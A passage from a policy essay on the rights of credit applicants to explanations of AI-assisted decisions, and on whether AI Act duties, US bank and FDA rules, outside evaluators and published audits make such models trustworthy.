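Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see any of this. If the bank developed the model itself, it is both provider and deployer, and the instructions only pass from one department to another.

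### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The right applies if a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The 2026 amendments left the wording unchanged, and the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the current text in *Article 86*.

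Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this covers decisions in which a human took a real part. The applicant could learn whether the officer saw the model's estimate before forming her own view and was free to depart from it. It is less clear how much the applicant would learn about the model. A bank might claim that the main element of its decision was an estimate above the 10% limit. That would give the applicant nothing to contest, so a court that followed the reasoning in CK's case would probably ask for more.

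The right has several exclusions:

- It covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and education, and not the annex's entry for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply.
- EU law, or national law that complies with it, can create exceptions and restrictions.
- It applies only "to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide the right.

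In a footnote to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, reads the last exclusion to mean that Article 86 will not apply if the GDPR's right to an explanation does. But the words "to the extent that" suggest a narrower exclusion. If the GDPR covered the logic of a score but not the officer's use of it, Article 86 could still cover that use.

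### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Under the AI Act's original timetable, people could have used Article 86 from 2 August 2026. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), took effect a few days before that date and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. For the uses in Annex III, those rules now start on 2 December 2027.

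Article 86 depends on these rules. Annex III lists uses of AI, but Article 6 classifies systems with those uses as high-risk and exempts some that pose no significant risk. Until that classification applies, it is not settled which systems Article 86 covers. If Article 86 applied before these rules did, deployers would also have to explain systems whose providers did not yet have to give them instructions under Article 13.

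The better reading of Article 86 is that it has no practical effect before 2 December 2027, so a person refused a loan in December 2026 would do better to rely on other laws. An applicant could argue that it applies sooner, since its wording did not change and credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses.

### What consumer groups want, and what scholars doubt

BEUC published its paper in January 2026, when Article 86 was still due to apply that summer. BEUC wants official guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thinks it owes no explanation would have a short, fixed time to give its reasons for refusing. Under the guidelines, a consumer would first obtain the explanation and then, if it suggested a breach of the Act, complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

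Most ambitiously, BEUC argues that an explanation should let people recognise breaches of the Act, and could reveal that a system used biased data or was not properly validated. It draws an analogy with CK's case, in which the purpose of the explanation determined what it had to contain. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because Article 86 mentions the role of the system and the main elements of the decision, and a court would have to read those terms generously to include the quality of the training data. Guidelines cannot add duties that the article does not contain either, so BEUC is right to keep new legislation as a fallback.

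Some scholars doubt a better-worded right would help much. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that individual rights to an explanation place the burden on people who mostly lack the time and expertise to use them. CK's years in court over a small phone contract support this. Explanations given on request also tend not to reveal patterns, because each applicant sees only her own case. A bank could give a thousand women accurate explanations without any of them learning that it refuses women more often than similar men.

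### Rules written for lenders

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. It must either include the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. It cannot just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards.

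This duty is broader than the GDPR's because it applies whether a person or a program made the decision, but it requires less detail. The lender has to name only the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) advises in its official commentary that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to reveal the weights, what would have changed the result, or whether a figure was too high or too low.

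The CFPB told lenders in 2022 and 2023 circulars that a model's complexity does not excuse vague or inaccurate reasons, and that picking the closest item on a sample form is not enough if it was not the real reason. An agency can withdraw such guidance, but only Congress can repeal the duty to give specific reasons, because that duty is in the statute. The CFPB's November 2025 proposal to narrow Regulation B dealt with other matters, including the regulation's rules on indirect discrimination.

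The EU now has a comparable rule for lenders. Its revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also give their point of view and ask for a review.

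The directive applies even when the assessment is only partly automated, so it covers cases where a loan officer properly reviews a model's estimate. It therefore fills much of the gap that Article 22 leaves, a year before Article 86 could. However, the applicant's exact rights depend on how her country has written the directive into national law.

Quebec's private-sector privacy law requires a business to tell people when it makes a decision about them exclusively by automated processing. Since September 2023, they have also been able to ask which personal information the business used, and for the reasons and the principal factors and parameters behind the decision. The business must give them a chance to present their case to an employee who can review the decision. These rules require more detail than an American notice, but like Article 22, they do not apply if a human takes part in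 the decision.

### One refused loan

The scorecard gave the woman who asked for €15,000 a 12% estimate because she had been in her job only a short time and had missed a payment. The table shows what she could obtain under each law if she received the same estimate where that law applies.

| Law | If the software refused her by itself | If an officer refused her after a real review |
|---|---|---|
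| GDPR | Which data the bank used and how, in plain terms, and a chance to contest the result before a human | A copy of her data, including the 12% estimate, but no clear right to the logic |
| Consumer Credit Directive | An explanation of the assessment and the part automation played in it, and a review | The same |
| AI Act, Article 86, from December 2027 | Probably little beyond what the other two laws provide | The role of the estimate and the main elements of the decision, where the directive does not already cover them |
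| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The principal reasons, such as time in the job and a missed payment | The principal reasons for the officer's decision |
| Quebec's privacy law | The data used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters | No explanation under this rule |

A European bank could satisfy the GDPR by sending a rejected loan applicant a short letter. In it, the bank might explain that a longer time in her job would have lowered her estimated risk to 8%, that a clean payment record would have lowered it to 9%, and that either would have got her the loan. An American lender could give her just two reasons, "length of employment" and "delinquent past credit obligations", without telling her that improving either one alone would have been enough.

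If the missed payment is a clerk's mistake, all the explanations are useful because each should lead her to the mistake. In Europe, she can then have the record corrected. In the United States, if the mistake came from a credit report, another law entitles her to a free copy of the report and lets her dispute the mistake.

### Why these duties rarely reach the model's mistakes

Suppose instead that the data are right and the model is wrong, as with the self-employed man whose risk it overestimated because the bank had hardly any records of self-employed people. The bank can truthfully tell him that it refused him because of his type of employment, and that an employee with the same income would have got the loan. This explains why the bank refused him rather than someone else, but he would not learn from it that the model performs badly for self-employed people.

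A borrower who received a 3% estimate and defaulted gets even less explanation. The American rule gives him no notice, because the bank approved his loan, and Article 86 would cover only a decision that he considered harmful. He could use the GDPR to ask how the bank decided to lend, if the decision was fully automated. But the answer would describe how the model arrived at 3%, not why 3% was a poor guide to what happened. Anomaly attribution tries to explain that gap between prediction and outcome, and the people who want the explanation are usually the bank's own analysts.

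BEUC quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski as saying that what a right to information covers usually depends on the other rights it serves. People need to see their data to correct it, and they need to know the grounds for a refusal to contest it. None of these laws gives applicants a right to an accurate prediction, so none needs to require an explanation of how the model fails.

Knowing the model's error rate for self-employed people would help the self-employed man most. Article 13 will require the provider to give the bank such figures where appropriate, but the bank will not have to pass them on to him. He could complain to a data-protection authority, which can already demand any information it needs for its work, but it might not ask for these figures. It would be looking for a breach of data-protection law, and an inaccurate model does not always breach that law.

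## Does meeting the legal requirements make a system trustworthy?

The self-employed man whose risk the bank's model overestimated has no right to an accurate prediction. The AI Act is meant to protect him indirectly, mostly by putting duties on the company that provides the model. These duties, which the European Commission publishes online, cover risk management (*Article 9*), data (*Article 10*), human oversight (*Article 14*), accuracy and robustness (*Article 15*), monitoring after release (*Article 72*), and serious incidents (*Article 73*).

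| Article | What the provider must do | Quality it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify risks, reduce them and test the system | Safety and protection of fundamental rights |
| 10 | Check the data for gaps, errors and bias | Fairness and accuracy |
| 14 | Let people monitor, override and stop the system | Human oversight |
| 15 | Reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Accuracy and robustness |
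| 72 | Collect and analyse performance data after release | Reliability over time |
| 73 | Report serious incidents and investigate them | Accountability |

### What the duties demand

Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them as far as is technically feasible. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the Act gives no figures. If one company required a credit model to be correct for 80% of borrowers and a competitor required 90%, a model that was correct for 84% would pass at the first company and fail at the second.

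Under the article, providers must also consider how the requirements interact and find "an appropriate balance" between them. This allows for conflicts between fairness, robustness and accuracy, but leaves the provider to decide how to resolve them, for example which error rates to equalise.

Article 10 comes closest to addressing the self-employed man's problem. Training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for gaps that prevent compliance. A company with hardly any self-employed people in its records would have to notice this and work out what to do about it. Providers must also look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination.

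Checking whether a model treats ethnic groups differently requires knowing the ethnicity of the people in the data, and the GDPR restricts the use of such information. An existing exception lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, but they must delete it afterwards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, extended this exception to deployers such as the bank, but the new provision does not oblige them to check for bias.

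Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the bank's staff can notice anomalies, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. The design must also enable them to "remain aware" of their tendency to rely too much on the model. Awareness may not help much. In the hiring experiment, participants knew exactly which fact the AI lacked, and the AI's reasoning still drew them away from it.

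Article 15 treats accidental errors and deliberate attacks separately, as robustness research does. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, but the article does not specify how to measure this. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. However, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions, which gives the bank a figure to compare with its own results.

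### Who has to find the cause of a deviation?

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life to check whether it still meets the Act's requirements. If the loan model's accuracy falls from 90% to 84%, the provider has to detect the fall and decide whether 84% is still appropriate. The article does not require the provider to find out why accuracy fell, whether because the borrowers changed, the economy changed or a data feed broke. However, Recital 155 lists timely corrective action as one purpose of monitoring, and a provider will often need to know the cause to choose the right correction.

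Two other articles do require an investigation. Under Article 20, a provider that learns its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must "immediately investigate the causes", together with the deployer who reported the risk, if there was one. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident, normally within 15 days, but within 10 if someone has died and within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

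Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before an investigation alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This is sensible because an engineer who overwrites a faulty version may destroy the only means of reproducing the fault.

Most deviations never reach the threshold for reporting under Article 73, which applies to serious incidents. A serious incident means death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. In draft guidance from September 2025, the European Commission (2025) counted "significant drops in accuracy" as malfunctions, but a malfunction is reportable only if it has caused or probably caused one of these harms. An indirect link between the malfunction and the harm is enough,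 according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, which gives the example of an incorrect medical analysis.

So the bank's six-point loss of accuracy would probably not count by itself. If the new errors fell mainly on women and broke equality law, the provider would have to report and investigate them. If they fell mainly on self-employed people, it might not have to, because equality law does not generally protect people based on their type of employment. Neither article requires anyone to explain why a single borrower with a 3% estimate defaulted.

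### Sixteen more months

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for credit scoring and the other Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices now start on 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are in a chapter whose start date did not move, but they cover only high-risk systems, so it is unclear whether they have any effect yet, as is also the case for Article 86.

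Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amendments. The European Parliament's research service gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, dates the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. A European Parliament press release also places the final vote in June, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

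Many older systems will escape the new rules for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market before the start date comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. One sale before the start date can be enough to exempt later copies of the same type, so a company could sell a credit model to one bank in November 2027 and go on selling the unchanged model to others for years. If retraining counts as a significant change to the design, the exemption also gives providers a reason not to retrain a model whose accuracy is falling.

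The European Union justified the delay partly by the lack of harmonised standards. A provider that follows one of these technical standards is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards in May 2023. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one in August.

They have now completed one. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes a standard for quality management, which covers how a provider organises, documents and controls its work under Article 17 of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, records that the two bodies adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. The other standards were still in development in October.

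As well as standards, the Act still lacks national authorities in many member states, which missed the August 2025 deadline for naming them. The policy analyst Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that companies can show compliance without standards, but nobody can enforce the Act without national authorities. The director of an association of testing companies told Euronews (2025) that the outside bodies that assess some systems can't receive official recognition until member states name their authorities.

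### Comparing predictions with outcomes

American bank supervisors started from a different problem, the losses banks suffer when they rely on bad models. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* in April 2011. They told banks to have sufficiently skilled and independent people challenge every important model. This work included outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what actually happened.

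For a loan model, the comparison might run as follows. The bank takes 1,000 borrowers with estimates of 12% and finds that 150 have defaulted instead of the expected 120. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would move the number by a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 10

An excess of 30 is about three standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be luck. (In a recession many borrowers get into trouble together, so the true margin is wider.)

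The guidance then called for analysts to determine whether such differences came from an important factor missing from the model, another error in its specification, or chance, a question the AI Act mostly leaves out. It also treated staff overrides as evidence that a model probably needs revising if they were frequent or consistently improved on the model. Banks that bought models had to do this analysis too, using their own results. In April 2026 the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a version that keeps outcomes analysis but excludes generative AI.

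This is a better procedure for finding causes than anything in Article 72, but supervisors designed it to protect banks. A model that wrongly refuses self-employed people costs the bank some profit, but because refused applicants have no repayment record, there are no unexpected defaults for the analysts to investigate. Supervisory guidance also lacks the force of law, so its effect depends on what examiners press banks to do.

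### Medical devices that change after approval

A manufacturer may want to retrain a medical model after the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised it. Since December 2022, US law has allowed manufacturers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing each one, and the benefits and risks. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

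Suppose a company sells software that detects pneumonia on X-rays and expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner. Its plan might allow retraining on images from that scanner, provided that the new version detects at least 92% of pneumonia cases in a fixed test set. The company proposes the threshold, as it would under Article 9, but a regulator reviews the threshold before patients depend on it.

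The FDA's reporting rules also reach further than Article 73. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They must investigate each event and evaluate its cause. But these rules depend on someone noticing the event. If a model slowly gets worse at reading scans, each missed case may look like an ordinary human error.

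| Regime | What sets off an inquiry | Duty to find the cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Performance data collected after release | None stated |
| AI Act, Articles 20 and 73 | A risk to health, safety or rights, or a serious incident | Yes, on the provider |
| US bank guidance | Outcomes that differ from predictions | Yes, on the bank, but not legally binding |
| FDA incident rules | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | Yes, on the manufacturer |

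### Assessors inside the AI companies

Developers of the most advanced models have begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received access similar to that of employees. It compared them to the examiners that supervisors place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organizations publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

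METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this access. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An assessor that depended on the company's goodwill might not have published that. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers progress faster, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of material they can't see.

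Assessors with this kind of access could also check developers' accounts of their own failures, since they might be able to examine the old system and the training records. But comparing them to bank examiners overstates how secure their access is, because an examiner's access rests on law and a bank can't end it.

The White House has promised a broader arrangement, based on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should audit against.

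### The case for trusting a regulated system

The European Commission argues that existing laws were not enough for the problems AI creates, and that the AI Act ensures that "Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". This is a good argument. A loan applicant can't test a credit model, just as an airline passenger can't inspect an engine, but she can still have good reason to rely on the model if someone competent has to test it and is penalized for testing it badly. A provider that breaks the rules for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

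Unlike a good track record, enforceable duties also make an identifiable company answerable for the model and require it to keep monitoring the model after conditions change. If trustworthiness includes the qualities of the people who run a system, a law that holds those people accountable can directly make the system more trustworthy.

How much compliance tells the applicant depends on how many bad models also comply. Suppose 60% of the credit models on the market are good enough to rely on, and all of them pass. If a lax procedure also passes 80% of the bad ones, the chance that a model that passed is good is

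0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 65%

That is hardly better than the 60% she started with. If a strict procedure passes only 10% of bad models, the chance that a model that passes is good rises to 94%. Compliance justifies trust only in the second case, because a good model is then much more likely to pass than a bad one.

The procedure for credit scoring looks closer to the lax one. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can need an assessment by an outside body, so the provider of a credit model checks its own compliance. Fines for false declarations may lead companies to check honestly, but the deterrent needs working authorities, which many countries were slow to set up.

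### Acceptable to whom?

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU is wrong to base the Act on the idea that an AI system is trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in AI in the public sector and concluded that the EU had adopted a simplistic idea of trust and oversold what its regulation could do. People might trust a system more or less than it deserves.

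The wording of Article 9 supports them. It requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying by whom. In practice, the provider will usually decide. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 42 of every 1,000 applicants who would have repaid, and the provider finds this 4.2% rate acceptable. The rate could combine 3% of employees (27 of 900) with 15% of self-employed people (15 of 100). The provider is judging a risk that other people bear, and the self-employed applicants may never learn that anyone made the judgement.

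Defenders of the Act reply that every regulator has to accept some risk, because a lender that never wrongly refused anyone would have to lend to almost everybody. They also argue that the Act does more than limit risk. Constantino Torres (2024), in *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, reads Article 15 as tying trustworthiness to features of the system such as accuracy and robustness. The final text also gives people a right to complain to an authority, and Article 27 requires lenders to assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before using it.

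These replies answer the charge that the Act considers only risk, but not the complaint about who decides which risks are acceptable. Article 27 does not give applicants a vote on that, and a company could follow the procedure without consulting any self-employed people. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt seem right that acceptable risk is a weaker standard than trustworthiness, though a system with unacceptable risks could hardly be trustworthy.

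### Standards without thresholds

The first technical standard, on quality management systems, doesn't give providers a firmer requirement than "appropriate". CEN-CENELEC claims that this standard "changes everything", which is an exaggeration. A quality management system makes a company define its procedures, follow them and keep records. A company could do all this well and still sell a poor scorecard. The rest of the Act would have to prevent the sale, but it leaves the provider to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate.

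Lawmakers have a good reason not to set a single minimum accuracy for all systems. If 95% of borrowers repay, a program that approves everyone is right 95% of the time, and would pass a legal minimum of 90% without predicting anything. An error rate that is tolerable in film recommendations would also be alarming in cancer screening. The standards apply across fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, and Vera Lúcia Raposo warns in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that a standard that works in one field may be nearly meaningless in another.

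But there are options between one number for everything and no numbers at all. A standard for credit models could require providers to compare predicted and actual default rates at each level of risk, separately for the main groups of applicants, using the same definitions. It could do this without setting a pass mark. Buyers could then compare two models, which they can't easily do if each provider picks its own measure. Another option is the approach in the FDA's plans, where the manufacturer proposes a threshold for one product and the agency decides whether it is good enough.

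### Did the Omnibus fix anything?

Raposo mainly objects that the Omnibus moved deadlines without changing the Act's design. A provider that had no standard to follow in August 2026 may still have none in December 2027. She also thinks that complicated and uncertain rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time, and doubts that they protect fundamental rights any better. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis with other organisations, argues instead that the EU reopened safeguards before they had started to apply, and calls the process a vehicle for deregulation.

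Raposo and AlgorithmWatch both argue that the delay is no solution. Raposo wants a clearer and less demanding Act, while AlgorithmWatch wanted the EU to keep the Act as it was and focus on guidance, standards and enforcement.

Raposo slightly overstates her case. The Omnibus extended the permission to use sensitive data for bias checks, reduced overlap with the machinery rules, and required the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and product-safety law. The first harmonised standard also became applicable six weeks after she wrote. But none of these changes specifies what accuracy is appropriate or who judges whether a risk is acceptable, so she is right on the questions that matter most for trust.

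The delay was defensible, because if the duties had started in August 2026, many providers would have had to assess themselves without standards, and some countries would have had no authority to check the results. The lawmakers also chose fixed dates instead of tying the start to when the standards were ready, which makes another postponement harder without a new law. The drawback is that people whom high-risk systems assess in the meantime have to rely on older laws.

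### Does compliance improve outcomes?

Nobody can yet measure whether the Act's high-risk duties improve systems, because those duties have not started to apply. The nearest evidence comes from other rules and from audits that no law required.

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to applicants that the law also requires. The others may still have complied, because an employer can decide that its software doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. The AI Act similarly lets providers decide for themselves that a system on its high-risk list poses no significant risk. They must document that conclusion and register the system, which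 should make the exemption harder to abuse.

Audits of face analysis programs are a more encouraging case. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published the error rates of three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph, and all three did worst on darker-skinned women. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

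| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The companies named in the first audit improved greatly, and two of them were far ahead of the newcomers by the end. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, and the newcomers may have been worse from the start. Still, it suggests that companies fix a fault faster when outsiders measure every company the same way and publish the results by name.

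The AI Act does little of this for credit scoring. The provider chooses the measure, checks its own work and gives the accuracy figures to the bank. An authority can demand the documents, but a self-employed applicant can't use them to choose a lender. If banks had to publish how often their models' estimates were right for employees and for self-employed people, the applicant or a journalist could see which bank's model was least accurate for self-employed people.
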